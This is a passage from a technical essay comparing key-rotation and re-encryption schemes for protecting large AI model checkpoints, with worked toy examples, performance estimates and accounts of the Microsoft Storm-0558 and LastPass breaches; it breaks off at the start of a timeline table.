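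The 1998 scheme uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt. A toy version works modulo 23 with powers of 2. These powers repeat every 11 steps, so exponents are calculated modulo 11. Suppose the message is 6, the old private key is 3 (which makes the old public key 2³ = 8), and the new private key is 7.

1. The sender picks a random number, 5, and computes 6 × 2⁵, which is 8 modulo 23.
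2. The sender raises the public key to the same power. 8⁵ is 16, so the ciphertext is (8, 16).
3. The owner of the two private keys calculates the conversion key, 7 ÷ 3. Modulo 11 this is 6, because 3 × 6 = 18, which is 7. (It equals the message only by coincidence.)
4. The proxy raises the second number to the power of 6. 16⁶ is 4, so the converted ciphertext is (8, 4).
5. The reader removes the new key from the exponent. 1 ÷ 7 is 8 modulo 11, and 4⁸ is 9, the same as 2⁵. Dividing 8 by 9 gives the message, 6, because 6 × 9 = 54, which is 8 modulo 23.

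The proxy changed the second number from 2^(3 × 5) to 2^(7 × 5) without learning the message or either private key.

Anyone with the conversion key can also turn ciphertexts for the new key back into ciphertexts for the old one. In the example, 1 ÷ 6 is 2 modulo 11, so the proxy can square the 4 to get 16 again. Ateniese and colleagues list two more weaknesses. A proxy that can convert from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Carol can also convert from Alice to Carol without Alice's agreement. And if Bob and the proxy work together, they can calculate Alice's private key.

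In a rotation, the same calculation is dangerous in the other direction. A thief who has the old key, 3, and obtains the conversion key, 6, can multiply them to get 18, which is 7 modulo 11. That is the new key, so the rotation has not revoked the thief's access.

### Making the conversion one-way

Ateniese and colleagues fixed this with a pairing, a function that takes two numbers from one mathematical group and returns a number in another. Given gˣ and gʸ, it returns Zˣʸ, where g and Z are fixed public numbers. The proxy can then use g⁶ as its conversion key without ever seeing the 6 itself.

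With the toy exponents, the old ciphertext contains g to the power of 3 × 5 = 15, which is g⁴. The pairing combines g⁴ with g⁶ and returns Z²⁴, which is Z². This equals Z to the power of 7 × 5 = 35, so the new key has again replaced the old one, and the reader can remove the 7 as before. The pairing accepts inputs only from the first group, and its output is in the second, so the proxy cannot convert the result back.

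In this scheme, a thief who has the old private key learns nothing from the conversion key, because the thief could already compute it from that key and the new public key. If Bob and the proxy work together, they can obtain a number that decrypts the messages Bob was already allowed to read, but they can't obtain Alice's private key. Ateniese and colleagues then modified the scheme to rely on more standard mathematical assumptions, but the modified version requires two private keys for each user.

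One-way conversion is poorly suited to regular rotation because the proxy cannot convert a ciphertext a second time. A developer who rotates the wrapping key every year could use the proxy for the first rotation, but would have to unwrap and rewrap the data keys for the second.

### Why the checkpoint's own encryption stays the same

Public-key operations are slow, and each one handles only a small message. If each ciphertext held 32 bytes, the proxy would have to convert 62.5 billion of them to re-encrypt the 2 TB of weights. Systems for large files therefore combine proxy re-encryption with envelope encryption, and the proxy converts only the wrapped data key.

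Ateniese and colleagues built a file system using proxy re-encryption. An access control server stores the files' keys, encrypted under a master public key. When a user requests a file, the server converts its encrypted key so that the user's private key can decrypt it. The files' owner keeps the master private key offline and needs it only to create conversion keys. An intruder on the server finds encrypted file keys and conversion keys, but can't use them to open a file without a user's private key.

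This design would help in the running example if the wrapping key were a private key split among the five custodians. Three of them could jointly compute one conversion key, and the storage host could then convert the wrapped data keys of all 300 archived checkpoints without further help and without seeing the plain keys. The developer could also split the proxy's work among several machines, as in a design by Jakobsson that Ateniese and colleagues mention. Each machine holds a share of the conversion key, and the owner's keys stay safe as long as some of the machines are honest.

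But the data key doesn't change, so the exfiltration attack on ordinary rewrapping works here too. The public-key layer also adds a long-term risk, because the 1998 and 2005 schemes rely on exponents being hard to recover, and a large quantum computer could recover them. Someone who copies a wrapped data key today might be able to unwrap it with such a computer while the model still needs protection.

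### Changing every block without decrypting it

Updatable encryption replaces the data key as well. *QUICKeR*, by Lim, Goh and colleagues, describes the general method. The data's owner generates a new key and a short update token, and the storage host uses the token to turn the old ciphertext into one under the new key. In some schemes, the owner first downloads a small header for each ciphertext and makes a separate token for that ciphertext. In others, one token works for every ciphertext under the old key.

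The host can do this if the encryption uses a key-homomorphic function, F. This is a function of a key and a block number whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and whose outputs add up when the keys do:

F(k₁, n) + F(k₂, n) = F(k₁ + k₂, n).

The owner encrypts block n by adding F(data key, n) to it. The host changes the key by adding F(new key − old key, n) to the encrypted block. For this, the host needs only the difference between the keys, which can't decrypt anything by itself.

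A toy function multiplies the key by a public number for each block, modulo 31. The number is 9 for block 1 and 14 for block 2. If the old data key is 4 and the new one is 11, the token is their difference, 7.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain value | 10 | 20 |
| F under the old key, 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Old ciphertext | 15 | 14 |
| Amount the host adds (F under 7) | 1 | 5 |
| New ciphertext | 16 | 19 |
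| F under the new key, 11 | 6 | 30 |
| Value after subtraction | 10 | 20 |

Anyone who guessed one plaintext block could find this toy key by division. A practical scheme does the same calculation with points on an elliptic curve, where ordinary computers have no known efficient way to divide.

ReCrypt, the strongest of the three schemes in Everspaugh and colleagues' 2017 analysis, works this way. Like KSS, it splits the data key between the header and the storage and keeps a disguised hash in the header. A rotation goes as follows:

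1. The client fetches the header and unwraps its part of the data key and the disguised hash.
2. It picks two random numbers, one to add to the data key and one to change how the key is divided.
3. It adjusts the header's contents to match, wraps them under the new wrapping key, and sends the host the new header and the two numbers.
4. The host updates its part of the data key and adds the function's output to every block.

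The client knows how much the data key changes but sees neither the old key nor the new one. A thief who copied the old data key before the rotation can't use it to decrypt the new ciphertext.

Updating is slow because the host has to repeat the elliptic-curve arithmetic for every 31 bytes. The 2017 prototype took 2.4 hours to update 1 GB on one thread of a 3.8 GHz processor, or about 116 kB per second. At that speed, the 2 TB of weights would take 200 days and the full 14 TB checkpoint about 3.8 years. The blocks are independent, so 1,000 cores could update the weights in about five hours, but the developer would have to pay for 4,800 core-hours at every rotation.

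The prototype also needed 2.4 hours to decrypt 1 GB, so every machine that loads the model would need the same 4,800 core-hours. The ciphertext is about 3% larger than the plaintext, which adds 65 GB to the weights. Everspaugh and colleagues recommended ReCrypt for data that is very small or very valuable, and ideally both, such as payment card details, but model weights are much too large, even though they are valuable enough.

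### Recovery after a theft, and what tokens reveal

The goal of this work is post-compromise security, which means that someone who stole the keys before a rotation and has since lost access can't read what the host stores afterwards. Rewrapping doesn't achieve this if the thief took data keys, and some faster schemes don't achieve it even if the thief took only the wrapping key.

XOR-KEM, a very fast scheme in an appendix to the 2017 analysis, is an example. Its header is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the data key and the wrapping key, and its token is the XOR of the old and new wrapping keys. Suppose the data key is 0111 and the old wrapping key is 1010, so the header is 1101. If the developer moves to the wrapping key 0110, the token is 1100, and the host XORs it with the old header to get the new one, 0001.

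A thief who knows the old wrapping key and sees both headers can combine 1101 with 1010 to get the data key, 0111. Combining that with the new header, 0001, gives 0110, the current wrapping key. The thief can now open every checkpoint in the archive, including those that the developer saved after the rotation.

Rotating keys with XOR-KEM can be worse than never rotating them. A developer who never rotates knows that the one wrapping key is critical, but one who rotates yearly may leave retired keys on old backups, believing they are harmless, when any one of them can be used to recover the current key.

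ReCrypt avoids this problem by wrapping the header with proper encryption, but its tokens are still sensitive. In the toy example, someone with the old data key, 4, and the token, 7, can add them to get the new data key, 11. Lim and colleagues found the same weakness in all four updatable schemes they compared. An attacker with the token and the old key can return an updated ciphertext to its earlier form and decrypt it.

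Lim and colleagues also describe an attack in the other direction, which no updatable scheme can prevent. If an intruder copied a ciphertext before the rotation and later obtains the token and the new key, they can update the stolen copy and then decrypt it. For instance, the intruder might copy the encrypted weights in 2027, find the 2028 token in a server log and steal the new key in 2029. Lim and colleagues therefore want the host to delete each token as soon as the update is complete. Ordinary re-encryption creates no tokens, so it avoids both attacks.

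According to Lim and colleagues, some newer schemes do prevent tokens from working backwards, but they rely on slower public-key encryption. Fast symmetric operations alone cannot provide this property, because a symmetric scheme that had it could be used for public-key encryption. The owner would publish one key, along with a token that moves any ciphertext from that key to a second, secret key. Anyone could then encrypt a message under the published key and use the token to move it to the secret key. Because the token would be useless in reverse, only the owner could read the result.

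### Nested AES

A faster approach uses only ordinary AES. The host adds a new layer of encryption on top of the old one instead of replacing it. The client generates a new data key and sends it to the host in the token, and the host encrypts the existing ciphertext with it. A thief who has the old data key cannot decrypt the new outer layer. The host knows the key to the layer it has just added, but not the keys to the layers underneath.

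Boneh and co-authors published this scheme in 2020, along with a key-homomorphic one that replaces ReCrypt's elliptic curves with lattices, a different kind of mathematical structure that allows faster arithmetic. Lim and colleagues measured both on a modest Amazon cloud machine, together with ReCrypt and SHINE, another scheme from 2020. Scaling up their results for the largest file they tested with each scheme gives these times for the running example:

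| Scheme | Updating 2 TB | Updating 14 TB | Decrypting 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested AES | 11 minutes | 79 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| Lattice-based | 8.9 hours | 2.6 days | 10 hours |
| SHINE | 333 days | 6.4 years | 5.2 years |
| ReCrypt | 9.4 years | 66 years | 9.8 years |

These figures are rough and leave out disk reads and writes, which would probably take longer than the 11 minutes of encryption. Lim and colleagues tested SHINE and ReCrypt only on files of up to 10 KB, because neither handled larger ones efficiently. ReCrypt was about 17 times slower here than in the 2017 test, which used a different elliptic curve and a different machine. The order of the schemes is still clear enough, and only the nested and lattice-based ones are practical for a large checkpoint.

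SHINE offers somewhat stronger security than the others, including against an attacker who can get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted. It also uses one token for all ciphertexts, but this saves little data for checkpoints. The nested scheme needs an 84-byte header and a 184-byte token for each ciphertext, so the tokens for 300 checkpoints total about 55 KB if each checkpoint is one ciphertext. With SHINE, an attacker who has the old key would also need only the single token to roll back the whole archive.

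The nested scheme's main drawback is slow decryption. Every rotation adds a layer that the reader has to remove, so decryption time grows in proportion to the number of updates. Lim and colleagues configured the scheme for at most 64 updates and measured 102 milliseconds to decrypt 10 MB, compared with 8 milliseconds for ordinary AES-GCM. At these rates, decrypting the 2 TB of weights on one thread would take 5.7 hours with the nested scheme and 27 minutes with AES-GCM.

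The owner must choose the maximum number of updates in advance, and a higher limit makes the ciphertext larger and reading slower. With monthly rotations, a limit of 64 lasts a little over five years. After that, the owner must decrypt the checkpoint and encrypt it again, which removes the accumulated layers. The scheme therefore seems better suited to an archived checkpoint that nobody expects to load than to a model that servers load every day.

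### Rotating keys while people use the data

Lim and colleagues built QUICKeR, which they published in 2024, to change data keys continuously in a database that other programs are using. It has a hardware security module for the wrapping keys and a group of trusted machines that do the updates. A round of rotation works as follows:

1. An update machine has the security module generate a new wrapping key, then announces it to the database and after that to the programs that use the data.
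2. From then on, the database rejects new data under the old wrapping key.
3. The update machines give each stored object a new data key, wrapped under the new wrapping key.
4. Once every object has moved, the security module destroys the old wrapping key.

During the round, some objects are under the old wrapping key and others under the new one, so each object has a label that identifies its key. The database replaces the label, the wrapped data key and the ciphertext in one step, so a reader never gets a new data key with an old ciphertext. Each object also has a version number, which changes if a program saves new data during an update. The database then abandons the update, which would otherwise overwrite the new data with the old. For checkpoints, this check matters mainly when a training job keeps overwriting one object, such as "latest".

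QUICKeR can update objects with nested AES or by ordinary re-encryption on the update machines. Lim and colleagues used a single thread to change the keys for 500 GB of data, which took about an hour with nested AES and less than 70 minutes with ordinary re-encryption. The time grew in proportion to the amount of data, so 2 TB should take about four hours with nested AES and just under five with ordinary re-encryption. Nested AES saved little time in this test and slowed other reads and writes more than ordinary re-encryption did.

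Nested updates had an advantage when network bandwidth was scarce. Ordinary re-encryption moves each object out of the database and back, and in a test with a slow network, every increase in the rate of updates left less capacity for other users. Nested updates avoided this because they send only short tokens over the network. Lim and colleagues had expected ordinary re-encryption to do better when the database was short of processing power, but handling the network traffic used so much of the processor that both methods slowed other users sharply.

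They estimate that four update machines, each running one thread, could change the keys for a petabyte in a month. The 4.2-petabyte archive in the running example would need about 17 machines to finish in the same time. That is a modest number, but with ordinary re-encryption all 17 would handle unencrypted weights.

### Akeso

*Akeso* (Herwig, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2025) re-encrypts data inside the cloud, so customers avoid the fees for downloading it. Herwig and colleagues tried the simplest way to do this, which is to run everything in an enclave, a part of a processor that the cloud provider's own software cannot inspect. They found that it slowed reading and writing by up to 30% and was expensive to scale.

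Akeso therefore uses the enclave only for keys. The customer's staff and the enclave share a group key as the wrapping key. Each member holds one private key in a tree of key pairs and computes the group key from it and a few public keys. When a member replaces their private key, the group key changes for everyone, even if some members are offline. The work grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. A single replacement shuts out an attacker who had stolen the group key, provided the attacker doesn't interfere with the replacement.

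After the group key changes, the enclave generates another data key and encrypts the object's header under the new group key. It then passes the data key to an ordinary cloud program, which uses it to add a nested layer of AES to the object. The cloud provider sees the key to this layer but never the plaintext.

Every member can compute the group key alone, so one dishonest member could decrypt all the checkpoints. The group key therefore can't replace the running example's three-of-five split. A developer could probably keep that threshold, have the custodians wrap the keys, and borrow only the part of the design that adds encryption layers in the cloud.

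Herwig and colleagues tested Akeso on Google's cloud storage. Re-encrypting a 10 GB bucket of 2 MB objects with Google's customer-managed keys took about 18 minutes. At that rate, 2 TB of 2 MB objects would take two and a half days, though larger objects might be quicker. They report that Akeso was faster than the alternatives of equal or weaker security. With one rotation a month, storing 10 TB cost $307 a month with Akeso and $300 with customer-managed keys. The extra cost was proportionally higher for small buckets, at $76 against $64 for 10 GB. Their tests of reading speed used objects with a single layer of encryption, so they don't show how much slower reading becomes after several years of rotations.

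### The old ciphertext has to go

All of these schemes produce a new ciphertext, but none can make the host delete the old one. If the host keeps it, the update gives no protection against a thief who has the old data key and obtains that copy. The host cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, just as a custodian cannot prove that they have erased a share.

An honest host may also keep the old ciphertext by design. Lim and colleagues warn that many databases keep earlier versions of an object for long-running transactions, for crash recovery, or until the next clean-up. They built QUICKeR to avoid this in a single database but left replicated databases to future research. In S3, versioning or a compliance-mode lock would also keep the previous version, encrypted under the old data key.

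## Rewriting the checkpoint in full or in part

A developer that trusts its own machines can replace a data key by ordinary re-encryption, and with fast storage it can rewrite a 14 TB checkpoint in under an hour. The work becomes a burden when the developer keeps hundreds of checkpoints or has to repeat it whenever somebody leaves.

### One checkpoint

A full re-encryption goes as follows:

1. The custodians unwrap the old data key for the rewriting machine. The machine generates a new data key, and the custodians wrap it.
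2. The machine reads one segment of the checkpoint at a time, decrypts it, checks its tag, encrypts it under the new data key and writes it to a new location.
3. It reads the new copy back to verify it.
4. The developer switches its software to the new copy and deletes the old one.

The processor is rarely the bottleneck. In Lim and colleagues' tests on a modest cloud machine, AES-GCM decrypted about 1.25 GB per second on one thread, and newer server chips are much faster. Biggers (2025), who writes encryption code for the Linux kernel, reported 35.2 GB per second for AES on one thread of an AMD server processor. AES-GCM is probably somewhat slower on the same chip because it also calculates tags. According to AMD's *Accelerating Applications with AOCL Cryptography*, the company's library runs AES-GCM 1.89 times as fast as OpenSSL, a widely used alternative, on recent AMD chips.

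Suppose the storage can read data at 10 GB per second and write at the same rate. To keep up, the machine needs about 16 threads at the slower speed, or one at the faster. An ordinary server has enough cores for either, so storage and the network limit the speed. At that rate, the 2 TB of weights take a little over three minutes and the full 14 TB checkpoint takes 23 minutes.

Many connections are slower than that. *Mix&Slice for Efficient Access Revocation on Outsourced Data*, a paper by Bacis, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues on avoiding full rewriting, gave 50 gigabits per second as the speed of high-end AWS connections at the time. The 14 TB would take 37 minutes at that speed. The paper's test server had a connection of 750 megabits per second, at which the job would take more than 41 hours.

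Verification takes another 23 minutes at 10 GB per second. Checking the new tags would miss a memory fault that altered some weights between decryption and encryption, because a valid tag shows only that the segment decrypts to whatever the machine encrypted. The machine should therefore hash each segment as soon as it has decrypted the old copy, and compare that hash with the hash of the same segment decrypted from the new copy.

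The developer needs 14 TB of spare storage during the rewrite, which it can reuse for the next checkpoint. Overwriting the segments one at a time would take less than 64 GiB, but a crash would leave the checkpoint partly under the old key and partly under the new one, and the developer would have no complete old copy to restore from.

The plaintext appears only in the rewriting machine's memory, one segment at a time, unless the machine saves its memory to disk, for example in a crash report. But all the weights pass through that memory in 23 minutes, and both data keys stay there throughout. If an intruder copied the new key, the rewrite would be pointless. The developer should guard this machine as closely as the ones that load the model, and after a break-in should do the rewrite on a machine the intruder could not have reached.

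### Hundreds of checkpoints

Re-encrypting one checkpoint is practical if the owner accepts that exposure. ReCrypt avoids the exposure but would need 200 days of computing for the weights alone.

The number of checkpoints matters more. At 10 GB per second, re-encrypting the archive of 300 checkpoints would take almost five days, and an archive of 500 would take about eight, not counting verification. Adding machines helps only if the storage can supply data to all of them. Replicas add to the traffic, although the developer can re-encrypt each checkpoint once and copy the new ciphertext to the other locations. Sending the 4.2-petabyte archive of 300 checkpoints to one replica takes nearly eight days over a 50-gigabit-per-second connection.

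If the developer will never resume training from the older checkpoints, it can drop their optimizer state and keep only the weights. This reduces the 300 checkpoints to 600 TB, which takes about 17 hours to rewrite. The developer can also delete any checkpoint that nobody needs, which is faster than rewriting it.

### How often people lose access

Staff changes can force a developer to re-encrypt its archive repeatedly, whereas a theft may force it to do so once. In *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies* (2016), Garrison, Shull and colleagues simulated this for organisations that store encrypted files with a cloud provider they don't trust. In their model, each role gives its members access to certain files. When an administrator removes someone from a role, every file open to that role needs a new key, because the person may have saved the old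 ones.

Garrison and colleagues took the roles and permissions from six real data sets, including a university, a health care system and several sets of firewall rules. They ran 100 one-month simulations on each. The simulated administrators made between 0.6 and 2.2 changes a day, depending on the number of users, and up to 30% of the changes revoked access.

The results depended heavily on how many files each role could open. Removing one person from a role required new keys for about 10 files at the university, which had 493 users but only 56 permissions, and for tens or hundreds of files in most of the other data sets. One set of firewall rules had a role with all 590 permissions. In that set and one other, the simulated administrators changed the average file's key several times in a month.

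At the highest rates of removal, re-encrypting the files immediately would have increased the total number of file encryptions by 12% in one data set and 63% in another. At the university, the increase was under 1%. Garrison and colleagues concluded that immediate re-encryption was likely infeasible in most of their scenarios.

The figures are counts of files, not bytes, so they don't apply directly to checkpoints, but the pattern probably does. If one research team can obtain the data keys for all 300 checkpoints, each person who leaves the team triggers almost five days of rewriting. Six departures in a month would keep the machines rewriting almost continuously.

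A developer can avoid much of this re-encryption by limiting who sees data keys. When a custodian who never saw a data key leaves, resharing is enough. If only a few well-guarded machines unwrap data keys, and researchers use the model through those machines, a researcher's departure doesn't require re-encryption either.

Garrison and colleagues rejected proxy re-encryption of the wrapped keys because even a limited attacker could have saved the file keys.

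### Waiting for the next write

Many encrypted file systems postpone the work instead. Under this method, called lazy revocation, the system re-encrypts a file only when somebody next writes to it (Backes, Cachin and Oprea, 2006). Users then don't have to wait while the system re-encrypts every file that used the revoked key. In Garrison and colleagues' version, the administrator creates a new file key immediately, but readers keep using the old key until somebody saves the file with the new one.

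The justification is that the former user could already have read the current contents, so only later changes need protection. This complicates key management, since files that once shared a key may now have different ones.

Lazy revocation works well for a checkpoint that a training job overwrites every hour, because after an hour the old key protects no current data. A developer that uses a fresh data key for every save gets the same result without any extra system.

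Waiting until the next write to re-encrypt does not protect a finished checkpoint, because its weights are final and nobody writes to it again. The old data key keeps working for as long as the file exists, so an engineer who saved the key in 2027 could still use it in 2032 on any copy they obtained. The argument that a former reader could already have copied the data is also weaker for a file this large, because an engineer who could read the weights in 2027 may have managed to take only the key.

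A deadline would solve this. The developer could, for instance, re-encrypt its finished checkpoints at the end of each quarter if anyone with access to data keys had left. One five-day job would cover all of that quarter's departures, although the first person to leave could keep using a saved key until the job was done.

### Locking a file by changing a small part

*Mix&Slice* (Bacis, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to lock out former readers immediately by re-encrypting only a small part of each file. The method first mixes the file so that nobody can read any of it without all the parts. With ordinary encryption, re-encrypting one part would protect only that part.

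The mixing uses the fact that every bit of a 16-byte block that AES encrypts depends on every bit of the input. If four of the 16 encrypted bytes are missing, even someone with the key can't decrypt the other twelve without guessing the missing four. Repeated rounds extend this to larger blocks:

1. The owner cuts the file into macro-blocks of, say, 4 KiB, and each macro-block into 1,024 mini-blocks of four bytes.
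2. In the first round, AES encrypts the mini-blocks in groups of four neighbours. Each mini-block now depends on four of the originals.
3. In the second round, each group takes its four mini-blocks from four different groups of the first round, so every result depends on 16 originals. The third round brings this to 64, the fourth to 256 and the fifth to all 1,024.
4. The owner then slices the file. The first mini-block of every macro-block goes into the first fragment, the second into the second fragment, and so on, which gives 1,024 fragments.

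To revoke someone's access, the owner picks a fragment at random, encrypts it again under a new key and overwrites the old version. The former reader still has the original key but now lacks four bytes of every macro-block.

In the running example, a fragment of the full checkpoint is 13.7 GB, which takes 1.4 seconds to rewrite at 10 GB per second. For the archive of 300 checkpoints, the time falls from almost five days to about seven minutes. The storage host doesn't need special software, and the weights stay mixed while the owner replaces a fragment.

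After several revocations, different fragments may be encrypted under different keys. Bacis and colleagues manage these with key regression, which lets anyone with the newest key calculate all the earlier ones but no future ones, so readers need only one key. However, the machine that replaces a fragment has a key from which it could calculate all the others, so it needs the same protection as a machine that does full re-encryption.

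### The cost of mixing

Every reader has to undo the mixing, which takes five rounds of AES in this configuration. Bacis and colleagues measured 2.5 GB per second on a four-core desktop processor. At that speed, unmixing takes 13 minutes for the weights and 93 minutes for the full checkpoint. Converting an existing archive to the format also requires rewriting it once in full.

In the experiments for their later paper, mixing was always faster than the network, but the network ran at only 750 megabits per second. A server that can load weights at 10 GB per second would have to wait for the unmixing unless it had many more cores.

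Storage layout is another complication, because each macro-block is spread over all 1,024 fragments. In the simplest arrangement, a reader has to download every fragment before decrypting anything. Bacis and colleagues suggest splitting large files first. If the developer split the 14 TB checkpoint into 1 GiB parts, there would be about 13,000 of them, and each revocation would replace a 1 MiB fragment in every part.

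In tests on Swift, an open-source storage system, the method always gave higher throughput than rewriting the whole file when files were larger than 4 MB. The tests used one revocation for every 50 reads and files of up to 1 GB. A model in daily use might have thousands of reads for each revocation, so the slower reads would probably outweigh the savings. The method seems better suited to an archive that people rarely open.

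Bacis and colleagues believe that guessing the missing bytes would take too much computation to be practical. This seems doubtful for four-byte mini-blocks, which have only 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker can test each guess with five AES decryptions, one for each round, and can recognize a wrong guess because it produces random numbers, whereas real weights mostly fall in a narrow range. At the AES speed that Biggers reported, one thread could try every value for a macro-block in about ten seconds. The 2 TB of weights contain 488 million macro-blocks, so attacking all of them would take roughly 150 years on one thread, or less than a week on 10,000.

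A developer should therefore use the eight-byte mini-blocks that Bacis and colleagues also tested, with which guessing would take more than 2,000 years for each macro-block. The mixing needs nine rounds instead of five. Each revocation also rewrites twice as much, because a 4 KiB macro-block yields only 512 fragments. Their later paper adds a hash-based mixing method that allows even larger mini-blocks.

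### What a former reader could have saved

Mix&Slice doesn't lock out a former reader who kept the plaintext weights, or who kept the data key and the original version of every replaced fragment. Choosing which fragment to replace at random makes the second case less likely. Someone who saved half of the fragments has a 50% chance of having the right one after the first revocation. After revocations have replaced ten different fragments, the chance of having all ten originals is about 0.1%. Bacis and colleagues argue that anyone willing to store that much would have kept the plaintext instead.

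Their later paper describes a more efficient attack that uses an erasure code, a small amount of extra data that can replace lost data. The simplest is the exclusive-or of all the fragments. It is the size of one fragment, and combining it with any 1,023 of the fragments gives the missing one. A former reader who saved this code and the data key can undo the first revocation with certainty, whichever fragment the owner picked.

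Calculating the code requires reading the entire encrypted file once. Bacis and colleagues therefore see little danger where downloading is the main obstacle, since anyone who had downloaded the whole file could have kept it. But an intruder who can run programs next to the storage can calculate the code there and send out only the result. For the 2 TB of weights, the result is about 2 GB, which takes 16 seconds to send over a one-gigabit connection, while the weights would take hours.

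The owner can respond by replacing more fragments at a time. A former reader whose code is smaller than the replaced part recovers nothing, because one missing fragment makes the file unreadable. The table shows how much someone would need to have saved to read the weights later, assuming they can still get the current ciphertext.

| Method | What the developer rewrites | What the former reader must have saved |
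|---|---|---|
| Rewrapping, or lazy revocation of a finished checkpoint | Under 100 bytes | The 32-byte data key |
| Mix&Slice, one fragment of 1,024 | 2 GB | The data key and a 2 GB code |
| Mix&Slice, a tenth of the fragments | 200 GB | The data key and a 200 GB code |
| Full re-encryption | 2 TB | The data key and the 2 TB of old ciphertext, or the weights themselves |

With Mix&Slice, each gigabyte the developer rewrites is one more gigabyte that the attacker must already have saved. On fast storage, replacing one fragment of the weights would be only about three minutes faster than re-encrypting them all, which is too small a gain to justify letting a 2 GB theft succeed. Mix&Slice makes more sense for a large archive behind a slow connection, where full re-encryption could take months and might never happen.

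## Two breaches: Microsoft's unretired signing key and LastPass's stolen backups

Every method described so far depends on somebody changing the right key in time. In August 2022, the password manager company LastPass replaced some of its keys within a week of a break-in, but not the one that protected its backups. In 2023, intruders read government email with the help of a key that Microsoft had meant to retire two years earlier. Microsoft could make its stolen key useless once it knew about the theft, but LastPass could do nothing about the data already stolen.

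### Microsoft's key from 2016

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the company's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that names the user. The system signs the token with a private key, and the email service checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone with the private key can make a valid token for another person without knowing their password.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this in May and June 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public account. The Board, a US panel of government and private-sector experts, links the group to the Chinese government. The intruders got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, as well as 503 related personal accounts. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador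 to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but didn't invalidate it until June 24, 2023, about 27 months late. The Cyber Safety Review Board gives two reasons for the delay, which may describe the same events. One is that Microsoft ran into unforeseen difficulties while making its consumer key systems more secure. The other is that Microsoft replaced consumer keys infrequently and by hand, then stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process.

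Microsoft had automated rotation for its enterprise keys and planned to do the same for its consumer keys, but had not done so by 2023. It also had no system to warn staff that an active key was getting old.

A consumer key should not have worked on government mailboxes. But Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and enterprise keys through one shared service without adequately updating the software that had to tell them apart. Enterprise email therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, which gave the intruders access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

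### How the key got out

Microsoft does not know how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it and that the attacker had a quantum computer. In September 2023, the company wrote that the key most probably came from a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. By Microsoft's explanation, a signing system crashed in April 2021, the dump ended up on the corporate network, and Storm-0558 reached it through an engineer's account.

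Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account between April and August 2021, but Microsoft never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that its post was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the signing environment through an operational error, but it had no logs to confirm this.

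The Cyber Safety Review Board concludes that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished automating it or set up alerts for old keys, although the Board does not know how the key leaked.

Retiring this key on schedule might not have kept Storm-0558 out. If the crash theory were right, the dump would probably have contained the replacement key instead, because the crash happened a month after the planned retirement. The replacement would still have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had also kept it for five years. Replacing signing keys every year would have made any key stolen in the 2021 intrusion useless by the end of 2022.

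### What happened when Microsoft retired it

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It noticed unusual access to its mailboxes on June 15, 2023, and contacted Microsoft the next day. After invalidating the key, Microsoft saw the intruders try and fail to make new tokens. Almost immediately, they turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes.

The retired key also helped investigators detect the intruders' activity and work out which accounts they had targeted. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the key, so every new signature had to come from the intruders.

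Retiring a key takes effect slightly less immediately than this suggests, because Microsoft also had to clear cached data connected with the key from other systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists this among the repairs Microsoft made between June 24 and July 3. The exact order is unclear, because the Board also writes that Microsoft realised only on June 26 that the intruders were using the 2016 key. Retiring the key ended the intruders' access to the mailboxes but did not recover the 60,000 emails they had already taken.

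### Rotation as a cause of outages

Changing a signing key can easily lock out legitimate users. If the issuer starts signing with a new key before every service has the matching public key, those services reject valid tokens. The same happens if the issuer withdraws the old key while people still hold tokens signed with it. A safe change has to go in this order:

1. The issuer publishes the new public key alongside the old one.
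2. It waits until every service that checks tokens has fetched the new key.
3. It starts signing with the new private key.
4. It waits until the last token signed with the old key has expired.
5. It withdraws the old public key, and all services stop accepting it.

It is tempting to stop rotating keys after an accident, because an outage gets attention within minutes, whereas an old key causes no visible trouble until somebody steals it. Suspending a faulty procedure for a few weeks may be sensible, but Microsoft's suspension had no effective deadline. The Cyber Safety Review Board calls the decision to stop, together with the failure to prioritise automation, a troubling example of how the company weighed security risks.

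A developer with a split wrapping key could face the same choice. If a share refresh went wrong during a training run and the custodians could not unwrap the latest checkpoint after a crash, thousands of GPUs would stand idle, and the developer might well suspend further refreshes. At the 1% monthly risk per custodian assumed earlier, a 27-month suspension raises the chance that an attacker collects three matching shares from about 0.03% to 9%. A developer that suspends refreshes should therefore set a date for resuming them and an alarm that goes off if that date passes.

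The main danger in rotating a wrapping key comes at the end, when the developer destroys the old key. An issuer that withdraws a signing key too early can publish it again, but nobody can restore a destroyed wrapping key.

### LastPass's backups

LastPass stores its customers' passwords in encrypted vaults and kept backup copies of its database in Amazon S3. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated the theft of these backups and fined the company £1,228,283. The ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) is based largely on information LastPass provided.

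To download a readable backup, an intruder needed two things:

- an access key, which identifies a customer's software to Amazon
- the backup key, which LastPass had to send to S3 with each request so that S3 could decrypt the data.

LastPass stored the backup key, encrypted, in a source code repository. The key that decrypted it was in the work password vaults of four senior employees. This resembles envelope encryption, with the second key as the wrapping key, but each of the four had the whole wrapping key. An intruder had to compromise only one of them, whereas the split in the running example would require compromising three people.

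The theft and the response overlapped:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
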